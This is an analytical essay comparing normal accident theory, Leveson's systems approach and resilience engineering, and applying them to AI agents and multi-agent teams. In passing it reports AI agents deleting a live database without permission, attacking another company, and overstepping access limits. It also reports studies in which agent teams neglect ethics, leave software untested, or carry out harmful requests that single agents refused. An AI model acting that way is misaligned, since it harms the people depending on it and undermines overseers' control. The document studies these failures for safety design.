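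The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, extended this argument and suggested that redundancy may do more harm than good. Bunn responds to him in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, which discusses security at nuclear sites. Adding guards can make each guard feel less responsible, but Bunn points out, and Sagan acknowledges, that this shows only that planners should think carefully about how many to use. Extra guards might still bring a large benefit.

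Dulac, Marais and Leveson agree with Perrow about redundancy but object that he considers no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, separate its parts, or install interlocks that block a dangerous sequence of actions. Designers don't have to predict every cause of an accident. Lifeboats, for example, can save passengers whatever sinks the ship.

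The objection is a fair response to Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable, but it does not account for some of his recommendations. In the encyclopedia article, he proposes making dangerous systems more linear, shrinking them, moving them away from cities and separating their parts, for instance by not storing spent fuel on top of reactors. He would abandon only systems with too much potential for catastrophe. He differs from Leveson mainly in doubting that owners will pay for safer designs, since complexity and tight coupling usually make a plant cheaper to run.

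### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also pose a dilemma for managers. They need central control, because events move fast in a tightly coupled system and only people at the top can see the whole of it. But they also need local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of the strange combinations of small failures that complexity produces. He doubted that any organisation could have both.

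A group of researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that they believed ran hazardous systems safely, which they called *high reliability organisations* (HROs). Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises their work on air traffic control, flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity grid that included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, yet even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft. According to the researchers, people in these organisations also agreed that safety matters as much as performance, and they learned from simulations and stories as well as from accidents.

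According to Dulac and colleagues, this does not refute Perrow, because the organisations were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. The seaman's authority works because it only allows stopping a landing, which is nearly always safe. The Berkeley researchers had themselves written that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work.

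Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe the carriers very differently. They call flight operations at sea the least stable environment they had studied, and add that nobody on or off the ship can know every task involved. But even when a job has too many tasks for one person to know, those tasks may not interact in surprising ways. Diablo Canyon is a better counterexample, since Perrow himself puts nuclear plants in the top right cell.

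Perrow lists air transport, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems, but adds that separation rules have loosened the coupling somewhat, so his view does not settle how to classify air traffic control. The two sides cannot settle the matter while each relies on judgement to place organisations on the chart of complexity and coupling. Perrow cites one study, by Wolf and Berniker, that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported his theory.

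### Resilience engineering and Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, the best-known figures in resilience engineering, also start from the view that nobody can foresee everything. They conclude that safety lies in a system's capacity to adapt when something unforeseen happens. An organisation builds that capacity by keeping spare time and resources, noticing early when they are running out, and helping its people to coordinate. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) connects this idea with the Berkeley tradition.

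To see how a system adapts, these researchers compare *work as planned* (often called "work as imagined") with *work as done*. At Three Mile Island, operators were supposed to lock the most important valves and record them in a book, but one testified that they sometimes did not keep the book up to date. According to Dulac and colleagues, studies of nuclear plant operators have repeatedly found that they modify their instructions, usually for reasons that make sense given their workload.

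Hollnagel developed this into a broader programme in a 2014 book. He uses *Safety-I* for the approach of keeping the number of bad outcomes low, and *Safety-II* for the approach of making as many things as possible go right. Suppose a procedure ends in harm once in 10,000 times. A Safety-I investigator studies that one case, whereas Hollnagel would also study the other 9,999, because he thinks the same everyday adjustments produce both outcomes. Perrow similarly complained that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at the scene without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

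Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, attacks the programme at length. She calls Safety-I a straw man, writing that in forty years she had never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee and prevent everything. She says Hollnagel attributes such beliefs to engineers with almost no examples or citations, and accuses him of confusing workplace safety, such as preventing falls, with the safety of designed systems. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it concentrates on human operators, whereas she argues that resilience has to be designed into the whole system. She calls the systems approach she favours Safety-III.

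Her paper deliberately covers only two of Hollnagel's books, and it contains part of the resilience school's defence. She notes with irritation that Hollnagel, after 200 pages of criticism, recommends keeping the existing methods and adding the study of what goes right. If so, Safety-II takes only time and money away from those methods, though she worries about that too. Woods's work is also harder than Hollnagel's to dismiss as a theory about operators. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) does not discuss her paper, but he treats resilience as a matter of designing networks of people and machines. He cites a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in which automatic systems sometimes overruled the crew or hid one another's faults, and crews played a central part in recovery by changing which systems were in use. Because something went wrong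 on all of these flights, the study cannot show how often crews' adjustments help or harm on ordinary ones.

Thousands of stops go right even though the train driver presses the door button early, so anyone who counts good outcomes could mistake the habit for harmless skill. Only an analysis of the hazard would show what the habit does when the wheels slide, but an analyst who had never watched drivers at work might not know about it.

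| | Perrow | Leveson | Resilience engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause of accidents** | Small failures combine in complex, tightly coupled systems | Controllers do not enforce safety constraints, sometimes with every part working | Everyday adjustments combine badly or cannot keep up with changing conditions |
| **Remedy** | Simplify, decouple, shrink or move dangerous systems, and abandon the worst | Analyse hazards early, then remove or control them | Study ordinary work, keep spare capacity, improve coordination |
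| **View of operators** | People who cannot understand the accident in time and get the blame | Controllers who need accurate feedback and a correct process model | The main source of adaptation |

All three schools look beyond broken parts and careless operators when they investigate an accident, but they would ask different questions about Three Mile Island. Leveson would ask why the indicator light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position, and why nothing measured the water level over the core. A resilience researcher would ask how the newcomer noticed what the others had missed. Perrow asked why the reactor had steam generators that could boil dry in two or three minutes, when other manufacturers' designs allowed 15 or 30.

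Their advice can also conflict. A thorough hazard analysis would reassure Leveson much more than Perrow, who expects some combinations of failures to escape any analysis. When workers depart from a procedure, Hollnagel sees their adaptation as a resource worth studying, while Leveson asks which safety constraint the procedure enforced.

### AI agents on Perrow's chart

An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database, often without a person approving each step. Most deployments of agents belong on the complex side of Perrow's chart. Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so they have what he calls a common-mode connection. Agents can also influence one another through files and messages in ways their designers didn't plan. Supervisors see logs and written explanations, which are indirect evidence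 of what a model is doing, and nobody can read its reasons directly from its parameters.

*Coupling* depends on what the deployer lets the agent do. If a person reviews an agent's code before it is used, the work can pause and mistakes are easy to discard, so the coupling is loose. An agent that can change live records is more tightly coupled. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent. Can you undo what it did?* describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, when no changes were supposed to be made. With a tested backup, the deletion would have caused only a delay. The same model can therefore appear in either cell on the right of the chart, depending on how it is deployed.

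Some writers think coupling is increasing. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* says AI models were complex but loosely coupled to other systems until OpenAI let them connect to outside services. DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026), which discusses the centres where companies watch for cyberattacks, warns that adding agents puts one complex, fairly tightly coupled system inside another. DomainTools sells security products and gives no measurements to support this judgement.

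Research on groups of agents supports the concern about complexity, though more by argument than by data. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes a name and some indicators for the point at which individually reliable models become unstable together. *EAIR* (2026), on agents inside companies, credits normal accident theory with anticipating some of its categories of risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) predicts that errors will cascade between agents and that a conspicuous failure will happen soon, but concedes that there was little data on real failures. Perrow's experience with the year 2000 computer bug suggests some caution. Many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

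In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack as an inevitable and even useful accident, because it gives institutions a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks. The essay does not show that the attack meets Perrow's definition of a normal accident, which requires several failures to combine unexpectedly. In the purest cases, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. The essay also claims that Perrow never considered that a society might prefer occasional accidents to the cost of redesign. But he wrote in 1981 that people must run some risk to have railways and large buildings, and he favored abandoning only systems that could kill hundreds at once or contaminate large areas. The underlying disagreement is about whether AI agents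 could do harm on that scale.

Other papers use Perrow's theory to support different conclusions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) interprets him as saying that catastrophe is structurally inevitable in such systems, whereas *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) combines his idea with Leveson's and recommends redesign and better controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires explaining which interactions matter there.

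Calling a failure a normal accident can also hide a decision that contributed to it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, rejects the label for the failure of a Patriot missile battery, although the system was complex and tightly coupled. The battery's computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Anyone who calls an AI failure a normal accident should first check whether the developer already knew of the fault and had a remedy.

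## Safety as an emergent property, and the replies that it can be divided among parts

Perrow, Leveson and the resilience researchers all deny that approving parts one at a time can establish safety. Their usual reason is that safety is an emergent property. Writers on safety use *emergent* in at least four senses, and the choice of sense affects whether engineers can set safety limits for each part. They can do so if safety merely depends on how the parts fit together, since the limits for each part can allow for the others, but not if safety has no traceable connection with the parts.

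### Four senses of "emergent"

Leveson illustrates the claim with a gun. Firing it in an empty desert harms nobody, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall may kill people, even though the gun is just as reliable and the shooter pulls the same trigger. In this sense safety depends on context, which is true but fairly modest. The danger also depends on the gun, since a water pistol would be harmless in both places. A bullet's ability to kill anyone within range is a property of the gun alone, and a person who knows about it and knows where the people are can predict both outcomes. Stoop (2016), in *Safety; a system state or property?*, argues that the account should include hazards intrinsic to a technology as well as the relations within the system.

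Safety can also *depend on interactions*. In the English reactor whose computer held the cooling water at its low initial rate, adding catalyst was safe with plenty of water running and dangerous without it. An inspector could have judged the reactor's safety only by examining both the catalyst valve and the water valve.

A stronger claim is that nobody can *in practice predict* the safety of the whole from the parts. Leveson follows systems theory in sorting problems by how well they can be analysed. Engineers can study a simple structure piece by piece because they know how the pieces affect one another. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but the molecules are so numerous and so alike that averages are dependable. Software, living things and organisations have too many parts to study piece by piece and too much structure for averages to be dependable. Perrow's argument about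 combinations of valves at Three Mile Island is of the same kind. It concerns what analysts can manage, so better tools could weaken it.

The strongest claim is that safety cannot be reduced to the parts even in principle, so that someone who knew every component, every connection and the laws of nature still could not work out whether the system is safe. Leveson sometimes seems to suggest this when she calls emergent properties "irreducible" at their own level. But her example is the shape of an apple, which she says is eventually explainable in terms of its cells. Her point is that a description of single cells lacks the terms to describe the apple's shape. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes a similarly modest claim, that safety is emergent because a description that is short for the whole system becomes needlessly complicated at the level of components.

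Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A *weakly emergent* property follows from the parts and their arrangement, but people may discover it only by working through the behaviour, for instance in a simulation. A *strongly emergent* property would not follow even in principle, and the usual candidate is consciousness. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby mentions phantom traffic jams, which form with nothing blocking the road. These are weakly emergent. A jam is not a property of any single car, but a simulation of drivers who each brake a little late will produce one.

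The engineers' arguments do not need strong emergence. Context and interactions are enough to show that approving each part separately does not ensure a safe system. Showing that even a careful analysis of the whole may miss something, as Perrow believes, requires weak emergence. Strong emergence would undermine Leveson's method, STPA, because it derives limits on each component from the hazards of the whole system. In her column for Communications of the ACM, she says that analysts can usually trace system hazards down to the behaviour of components, but cannot determine whether a system is safe by combining assessments of its components in isolation.

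### Two agents on one cable

Suppose two AI agents schedule the machines in a workshop, and a single cable feeds all of them. The cable overheats above 100 amps. A tester runs the first agent with the second switched off and approves it to draw up to 60 amps. Another tester does the same for the second agent. When the workshop is busy, both agents draw their approved 60 amps, the cable carries 120, and its insulation catches fire.

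Anyone who knew about both agents could have predicted this by addition. A simple remedy is to limit each agent to 50 amps, or to set any other pair of limits that adds up to 100 amps or less.

Fixed limits waste capacity, though. If the first agent needs 70 amps one day and the second needs 10, the total of 80 is safe but the limits forbid it. On a graph with one agent's current along each axis, the safe combinations fill a triangle with an area of 5,000. The two limits of 50 allow only a square inside it with an area of 2,500. No other pair of fixed limits allows more, so at least half the safe combinations are always lost. With ten agents limited to 10 amps each, the limits allow only about one safe combination in 2,800.

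The agents could instead read a meter and use whatever capacity is left, which would allow the 70 and the 10. But if both read the meter while it shows zero and each then starts 60 amps of machinery, the cable carries 120 again. The designers could add a scheduler that grants current to one request at a time. The scheduler would be a new component whose only purpose is to keep the total under 100, which is what Leveson means by a controller enforcing a safety constraint.

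### Contracts between components

The workshop example suggests a reply to the emergence claim, which is that engineers can write the relevant facts about the rest of the system into each part's specification. Such a specification, called a *contract*, states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The first agent's approval at 60 amps was sound if the second agent never drew more than 40 amps. Nobody wrote that assumption down, and the second agent's approval did not guarantee it.

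Leveson says that the safety of a component, unlike its reliability, has no meaning outside a specific environment. But reliability is also defined under "given conditions", and she concedes in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can affect a component's reliability. A contract states the conditions for a component's safety in the same way.

Computer scientists have a formal rule for combining contracts. Let ⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩ mean that component A guarantees property p as long as its environment delivers property q, and let A ∥ B stand for A and B running together. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, describes the *assume-guarantee* rule in words that amount to this:

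> If ⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩ and ⟨p⟩ B ⟨q⟩, then A ∥ B guarantees both p and q.

The rule looks circular. If two people each promise to be polite as long as the other is, both can be rude without breaking a promise. Rushby notes that the rule holds only under various technical conditions, and a typical one removes the circularity by ordering the guarantees in time. Both guarantees must hold at the start, and each component must meet its guarantee at every step if the other has met its own at all earlier steps. Neither component can then be the first to fail, so both guarantees always hold.

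In the workshop, p is "the first agent draws at most 50 amps" and q is the same for the second agent. It is also necessary to show that p and q together imply the system's safety constraint, a total of at most 100 amps. Here that only requires adding the two limits.

*Compositional verification* uses contracts to check large systems piece by piece. Two programs with 1,000 states each can have a million states in combination, and ten such programs can have 10³⁰. Checking each of the ten against its own contract requires examining only 10,000 states, plus proving that the contracts fit together. This reduction matters because real systems have so many states. Leveson cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ for an aircraft collision-avoidance system alone.

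Dividing safety among components can work in small systems. *Safety-Oriented Design of Component Assemblies using Safety Interfaces* (Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2006) analyses a cruise controller with four components and 18 ways for them to fail. It uses compositional rules to work out how single faults and pairs of faults affect one safety property of the whole assembly. *Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Safe Component Behaviours* (Chilton, Jonsson and Kwiatkowska, 2013) gives a framework that is *sound* (it proves nothing false) and *complete* (it can prove whatever is true in its terms). Its "safety properties" are narrower than safety in Leveson's sense, because they concern the order of a component's inputs and outputs, and a system can exchange messages in the right order and still injure someone.

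Analysts can also use a computer to find the assumptions. Rushby's example is a *self-checking pair*, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker raises an alarm if their answers differ. His program searched for cases in which the checker would pass a wrong answer, and he added an assumption to rule out each one. In one case both processors are healthy, but faulty wiring delivers different wrong inputs that happen to produce the same wrong output. Suppose the processors round a temperature to the nearest ten and the true value is 34. If one receives 41 and the other 43, both output 40 instead of 30, so the checker raises no alarm. Designers can remove this case by having each processor also send its input to the checker, but they must still rule out wiring that sends the same wrong input to both. An analysis of only how each processor might break would have missed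 both cases, so a formal treatment of components can find some of the interactions that Leveson worries about.

### What a contract takes for granted

The proof about the workshop starts from the cable's 100-amp limit, which somebody had to know because testing the agents would not have revealed it. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* describes systems whose builders verify every component, verify that the whole has the properties they require, and then see it fail because of a property they had not thought to require. Leveson makes a related objection, that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

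A contract also covers only the interactions it lists. If the machines in the workshop share a ventilation duct as well as a cable, limits on current do nothing about fumes. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, so engineers use *partitioning* to stop a faulty program from writing into another program's memory, monopolising the processor or flooding the network. Partitioning removes many unintended routes between components, but it does not ensure that the intended exchanges are correct, and Rushby thinks most kinds of safety depend on that.

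Finally, the assumptions have to be true in service. According to Leveson, the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was perfectly safe in that rocket, but reusing it in Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. If a component might not meet a guarantee, something in the system has to enforce it. In the workshop, a circuit breaker on each agent's supply, set to trip at 50 amps, would enforce the contract whatever the agents did. Some aircraft have a very simple monitor that shuts down a more complicated component if that component violates a safety property. Rushby warns that this often turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which helps only if the rest of the system can cope with the loss.

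These conditions are easier to meet when one company designs all the parts. They are harder to meet for general-use components because, as Rushby points out, the developers don't know about one another's work and would need unusual foresight to write assumptions and guarantees that fit. One solution is to prove that a component works with an idealised partner, then show that the real partner behaves at least as well. Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, adds that composition is easy when parts interact little, as in cars of the 1960s, and gets harder as they interact more. Likewise, he explains that the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines because it has to consider how components behave together.

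Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, tested whether safety goals for a semi-autonomous vehicle could be divided among its subsystems. They defined emergent and composable behaviour mathematically and identified special cases in which engineers can partially divide an emergent safety goal. They then derived goals for the vehicle's main subsystems and ran monitors at both levels. Some violations of the system's goals also triggered subsystem monitors, but others did not, which showed that the subsystem goals did not fully cover the system's goals and that the system-level monitors were still needed. The combined monitoring also caught safety errors that a human tester might have missed.

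Security researchers have proved that some properties can hold for each of two systems but fail when the systems are connected. *Noninterference* requires that what an ordinary user sees does not depend on what users with access to secrets do. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that a version of it for nondeterministic systems can fail in this way. He also defined a stricter property that still holds when systems that have it are connected.

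Secrecy can fail when separate disclosures are combined. For example, one office might publish the average salary of ten employees, £40,000, and another the average for nine of them, £39,000. Neither figure alone reveals what anyone earns, but a reader who has both can subtract the nine employees' total pay, £351,000, from the total for all ten, £400,000, and learn that the tenth earns £49,000.

### Models that behave differently in a team

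*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it together. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which is forbidden and requires the other two. For example, if one agent can only read medical records and another can only publish web pages, the two together can publish medical records. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe alone on every input but unsafe as a pair.

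Both proofs show that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem. But a designer who knows which combination is forbidden can withhold one of its ingredients from every agent. Like lowering the workshop's limits, this also prevents some harmless uses. The paper's theorem applies when whoever approves the agents ignores the combination.

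In the workshop, each agent behaved the same way in the group as it had alone, and only the total was wrong. Leveson lists this consistency among the assumptions behind studying parts separately. The assumption is doubtful for language models, because a model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, and a role description or a message from another agent changes that text.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in discussions of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, every model found the harm more acceptable after a discussion. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that groups of models settling on shared conventions can develop a bias that no member has alone, and that its strength and form change with the size of the group. In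 both experiments, groups differed from their individual members, but neither experiment involved agents doing a job.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested a setting closer to a workplace in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same model 12 tasks to do either alone or as a team with assigned roles. Ten tasks were consultancy proposals based on conduct that American regulators had punished, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects. Another model scored the proposals against principles from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

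With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, where the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored highly, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also gave the single agents higher ethics ratings, 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

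The transcripts suggest why. Agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, seldom considered ethics. Some agents raised concerns by email, but colleagues ignored them and then left them off later messages. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. The researchers also sampled 90 arrangements of the consultancy with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and found the gap did not depend strongly on any of these factors.

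Changing the model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consultancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about treating patients for sepsis. In a news recommendation task it stayed at 0.142, because the single agent and the team improved by the same amount. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though for different reasons. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides, since teams can behave worse than their members, but a better component sometimes fixes the problem.

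### Where a team's safety goal gets lost

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) returned to the sepsis task with five Claude models to find the cause. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat. Treatment costs $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000.

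No software could both catch 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27. Even if the software chose them perfectly, the average cost would be $1,445. At $1,000 it could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. The experiment therefore measures which goal the builders give up. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the aligned one, so a team's lower score shows that the team departed from what the model does alone.

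With the three more capable models, the team's software caught a far smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In the news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How Mythos Preview's team would treat sepsis patients could not have been predicted from the recommendation result.

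The researchers then had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After controlling for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This fits the *diffusion of responsibility* that psychologists observe in groups of bystanders, where each person expects someone else to act. The evidence is weaker for news recommendation, where the three behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

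Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements for the system with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change anyone's code. It brought the sepsis teams back into the range of the single agents. In news recommendation, it was less effective for Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. All five models come from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other developers' models.

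In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared models from six companies on 49 harmful requests. They gave each request to a single agent, and then to a pair in which the first agent could refuse or pass instructions to the second. The table shows the percentage of requests with each outcome.

| Model | Alone: fully complied | Pair: first agent passed on the harmful aim | Pair: second agent fully carried out its instructions |
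|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6 | 65.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3 | 30.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4 | 2.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5 | 2.0 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The researchers compare the first and last columns and conclude that delegation greatly increases harm for most of the models. But the last column counts any instruction that the second agent carried out in full, even if the first agent had removed its harmful aim. GPT-5's first agent passed on a harmful aim in only 2 per cent of cases, so most of the 36.7 per cent may have been harmless work, although the researchers think the harmful aim was often not completely removed. DeepSeek's harm still increases after allowing for this. Its first agent removed the harmful aim from 24.5 per cent of the requests, and even if the second agent completed all of those,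 at least 53 per cent of the requests were both harmful and fully carried out.

There are other reasons for caution. The first agent in each pair was under pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agent was not. No model was acceptable alone either, since the best refused only 59 per cent of the requests. For Claude, working in pairs reduced full compliance from 20.4 to 4.1 per cent, and the first agent refused more often than the single agent had. With 49 requests, though, that reduction is a change from ten requests to two.

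*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that agents overstepped their limits on information and resources more often when working in groups, but that more than half of the agents overstepped limits themselves. The developer therefore has both faulty agents and faulty interactions to fix. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found that the effects of several agents' safety training "do not simply sum" when the agents interact, and reports aligned agents that settled on a consensus and suppressed dissent.

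### What is left of the emergence claim

These experiments can be explained without strong emergence. Srinivasan and colleagues could trace most of the sepsis gap to particular things that agents did or failed to do, and could close it by rearranging the team. The experiments do show that, for at least some models and tasks, models that each behave acceptably alone can form a team that does not. They also give some support to the claim that people cannot in practice predict a team's behaviour from its members, since Mythos Preview's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

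Contracts are still a good way to divide safety among parts when the designers know the system's constraint and can enforce each part's share of it. With language models, the harder step is often guaranteeing that each agent will meet its contract. A test of a single agent shows what it does when it has the whole task and no one else to rely on, and neither condition holds in a team. Whether developers should still call the model itself safe or aligned is a separate dispute.

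*Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) defines emergent effects by the mismatch between the true specification of the whole system and the local version of it that each agent follows. This definition fits the workshop, where neither agent's limit covered the cable. It fits the sepsis teams less well, because the manager received the 95 per cent target in writing, yet agents could still stay within their own modules and leave the finished software untested.

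*Pandora's Toolbox* points out that a group of agents is formally one bigger agent, so a developer can test the team as a unit. This would have caught the sepsis gap before release. But a hospital that bought the software would use it alongside doctors and nurses, with a limited number of beds, so the team that passed the test would become one component of a larger system.

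## Requirements flaws and wrongly specified AI objectives

A contract between components helps only if it sets the right limits. In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She has examined hundreds of them over 40 years, and she says that none came from programmers making mistakes while implementing "correct, complete, and safe requirements". Where other people blame the program's logic, she always traces the fault to inadequate requirements.

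If she is right, much of the effort spent on software quality cannot prevent accidents. Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether they built the system right, from *validation*, checking whether they built the right system. A tester who compares a program with its requirements is doing verification, and will pass a program that does the wrong thing if the requirements call for it.

### What Leveson counts as a requirements flaw

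Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes three ways reliable software can be unsafe. One is that programmers may correctly implement a dangerous requirement. One military aircraft's computer balanced the release of bombs and empty fuel tanks to keep the load even. It also did this when the plane was upside down, and whatever it released dented the wing and rolled off.

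The requirements may also be incomplete. A test pilot in an F-16 commanded the landing gear up while the aircraft was standing on the runway, and the computer carried out the command because it did not check whether the wheels were bearing weight. Finally, the software may do something unsafe that the requirements never mention.

Omissions are common partly because of how engineers write specifications. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson complains that specifications describe normal operation well but seldom state what the software must not do, and that industry standards often forbid such negative statements. Yet most safety constraints are easiest to express that way, as in "do not shut off the engine above the surface".

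### The figures behind the claim

In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of errors that engineers had found during late testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Leveson puts the total at 387. According to a summary of Lutz's paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), 209 of these could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what in the development process had made that mistake likely.

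How well Lutz's findings support Leveson depends on whether we ask only what was wrong with the program or also why people made the errors. In about half of the dangerous errors (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software did not follow its functional requirements. An investigator who looked only at the program would blame the programmers. But Lutz found that people had mostly made these mistakes because they had misunderstood or failed to recognise the requirements, and in nearly half of the errors of this kind a requirement was missing altogether. Errors at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams.

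The engineers in Lutz's study also caught all of these errors before they could cause an accident. Testing against requirements is good at finding code that departs from them but bad at finding flaws in the requirements themselves, so the flaws that survive testing should mostly be requirements flaws. That may be why Leveson sees so few coding errors in accident reports. If so, testing is part of the reason they are rare, and a company that tested less because of her claim would probably see more of them.

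The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes.

| Primary cause | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

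Specification is the largest cause, but it accounts for only 15 of the 34 incidents (44 per cent). Even if the HSE had drawn the 34 at random from all such incidents, the true share could plausibly be from about 29 to 61 per cent. The sample is also old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition. Leveson might fairly add the changes made after commissioning, if engineers altered a system without reconsidering what it had to do. That would bring the total to 22 of 34, or 65 per cent, a clear majority but not "virtually all".

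Leveson's own sample in the spacecraft paper is smaller still, with five losses: the Ariane 5 rocket, the Mars Polar Lander, the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Milstar satellite, and SOHO, a solar observatory that stopped communicating for four months in 1998. She concludes that in every case the software did what its designers required and the requirements were wrong, "except perhaps" for Milstar, where an engineer had mistyped a number. She chose accidents that involved software and classified them herself. In some cases she had to look beyond the official reports, because several boards blamed the software without investigating why its developers had written it that way.

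*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* provides a check from outside Leveson's group. Its author, Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, worked with two assessment teams to classify 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. They judged that extra code would have prevented 22 of the incidents (40 per cent), including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This category also covers missing requirements. They attributed ten incidents (18 per cent) to programming errors in the traditional sense. Another 24 belong to neither group and involve problems such as wrong data, bad commands and faulty logic.

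All five of Leveson's spacecraft are among the 55. Prokop lists the Mars Polar Lander and SOHO as missing code, Ariane 5 and the Milstar launch as programming errors, and the Mars Climate Orbiter as a data error. Leveson finds requirements flaws in at least four of the five accidents, while Prokop's labels suggest two. They differ partly because Prokop was recording how the software misbehaved and left why people had written it that way to later work. Even so, two experienced engineers sorted the same five accidents very differently, so a percentage taken from either list depends heavily on who did the sorting.

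### Three accidents that test the claim

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function for quickly resuming an interrupted countdown. Ariane 4 had needed this function once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and could not use it, but the engineers left it in for "commonality", and it kept running after liftoff.

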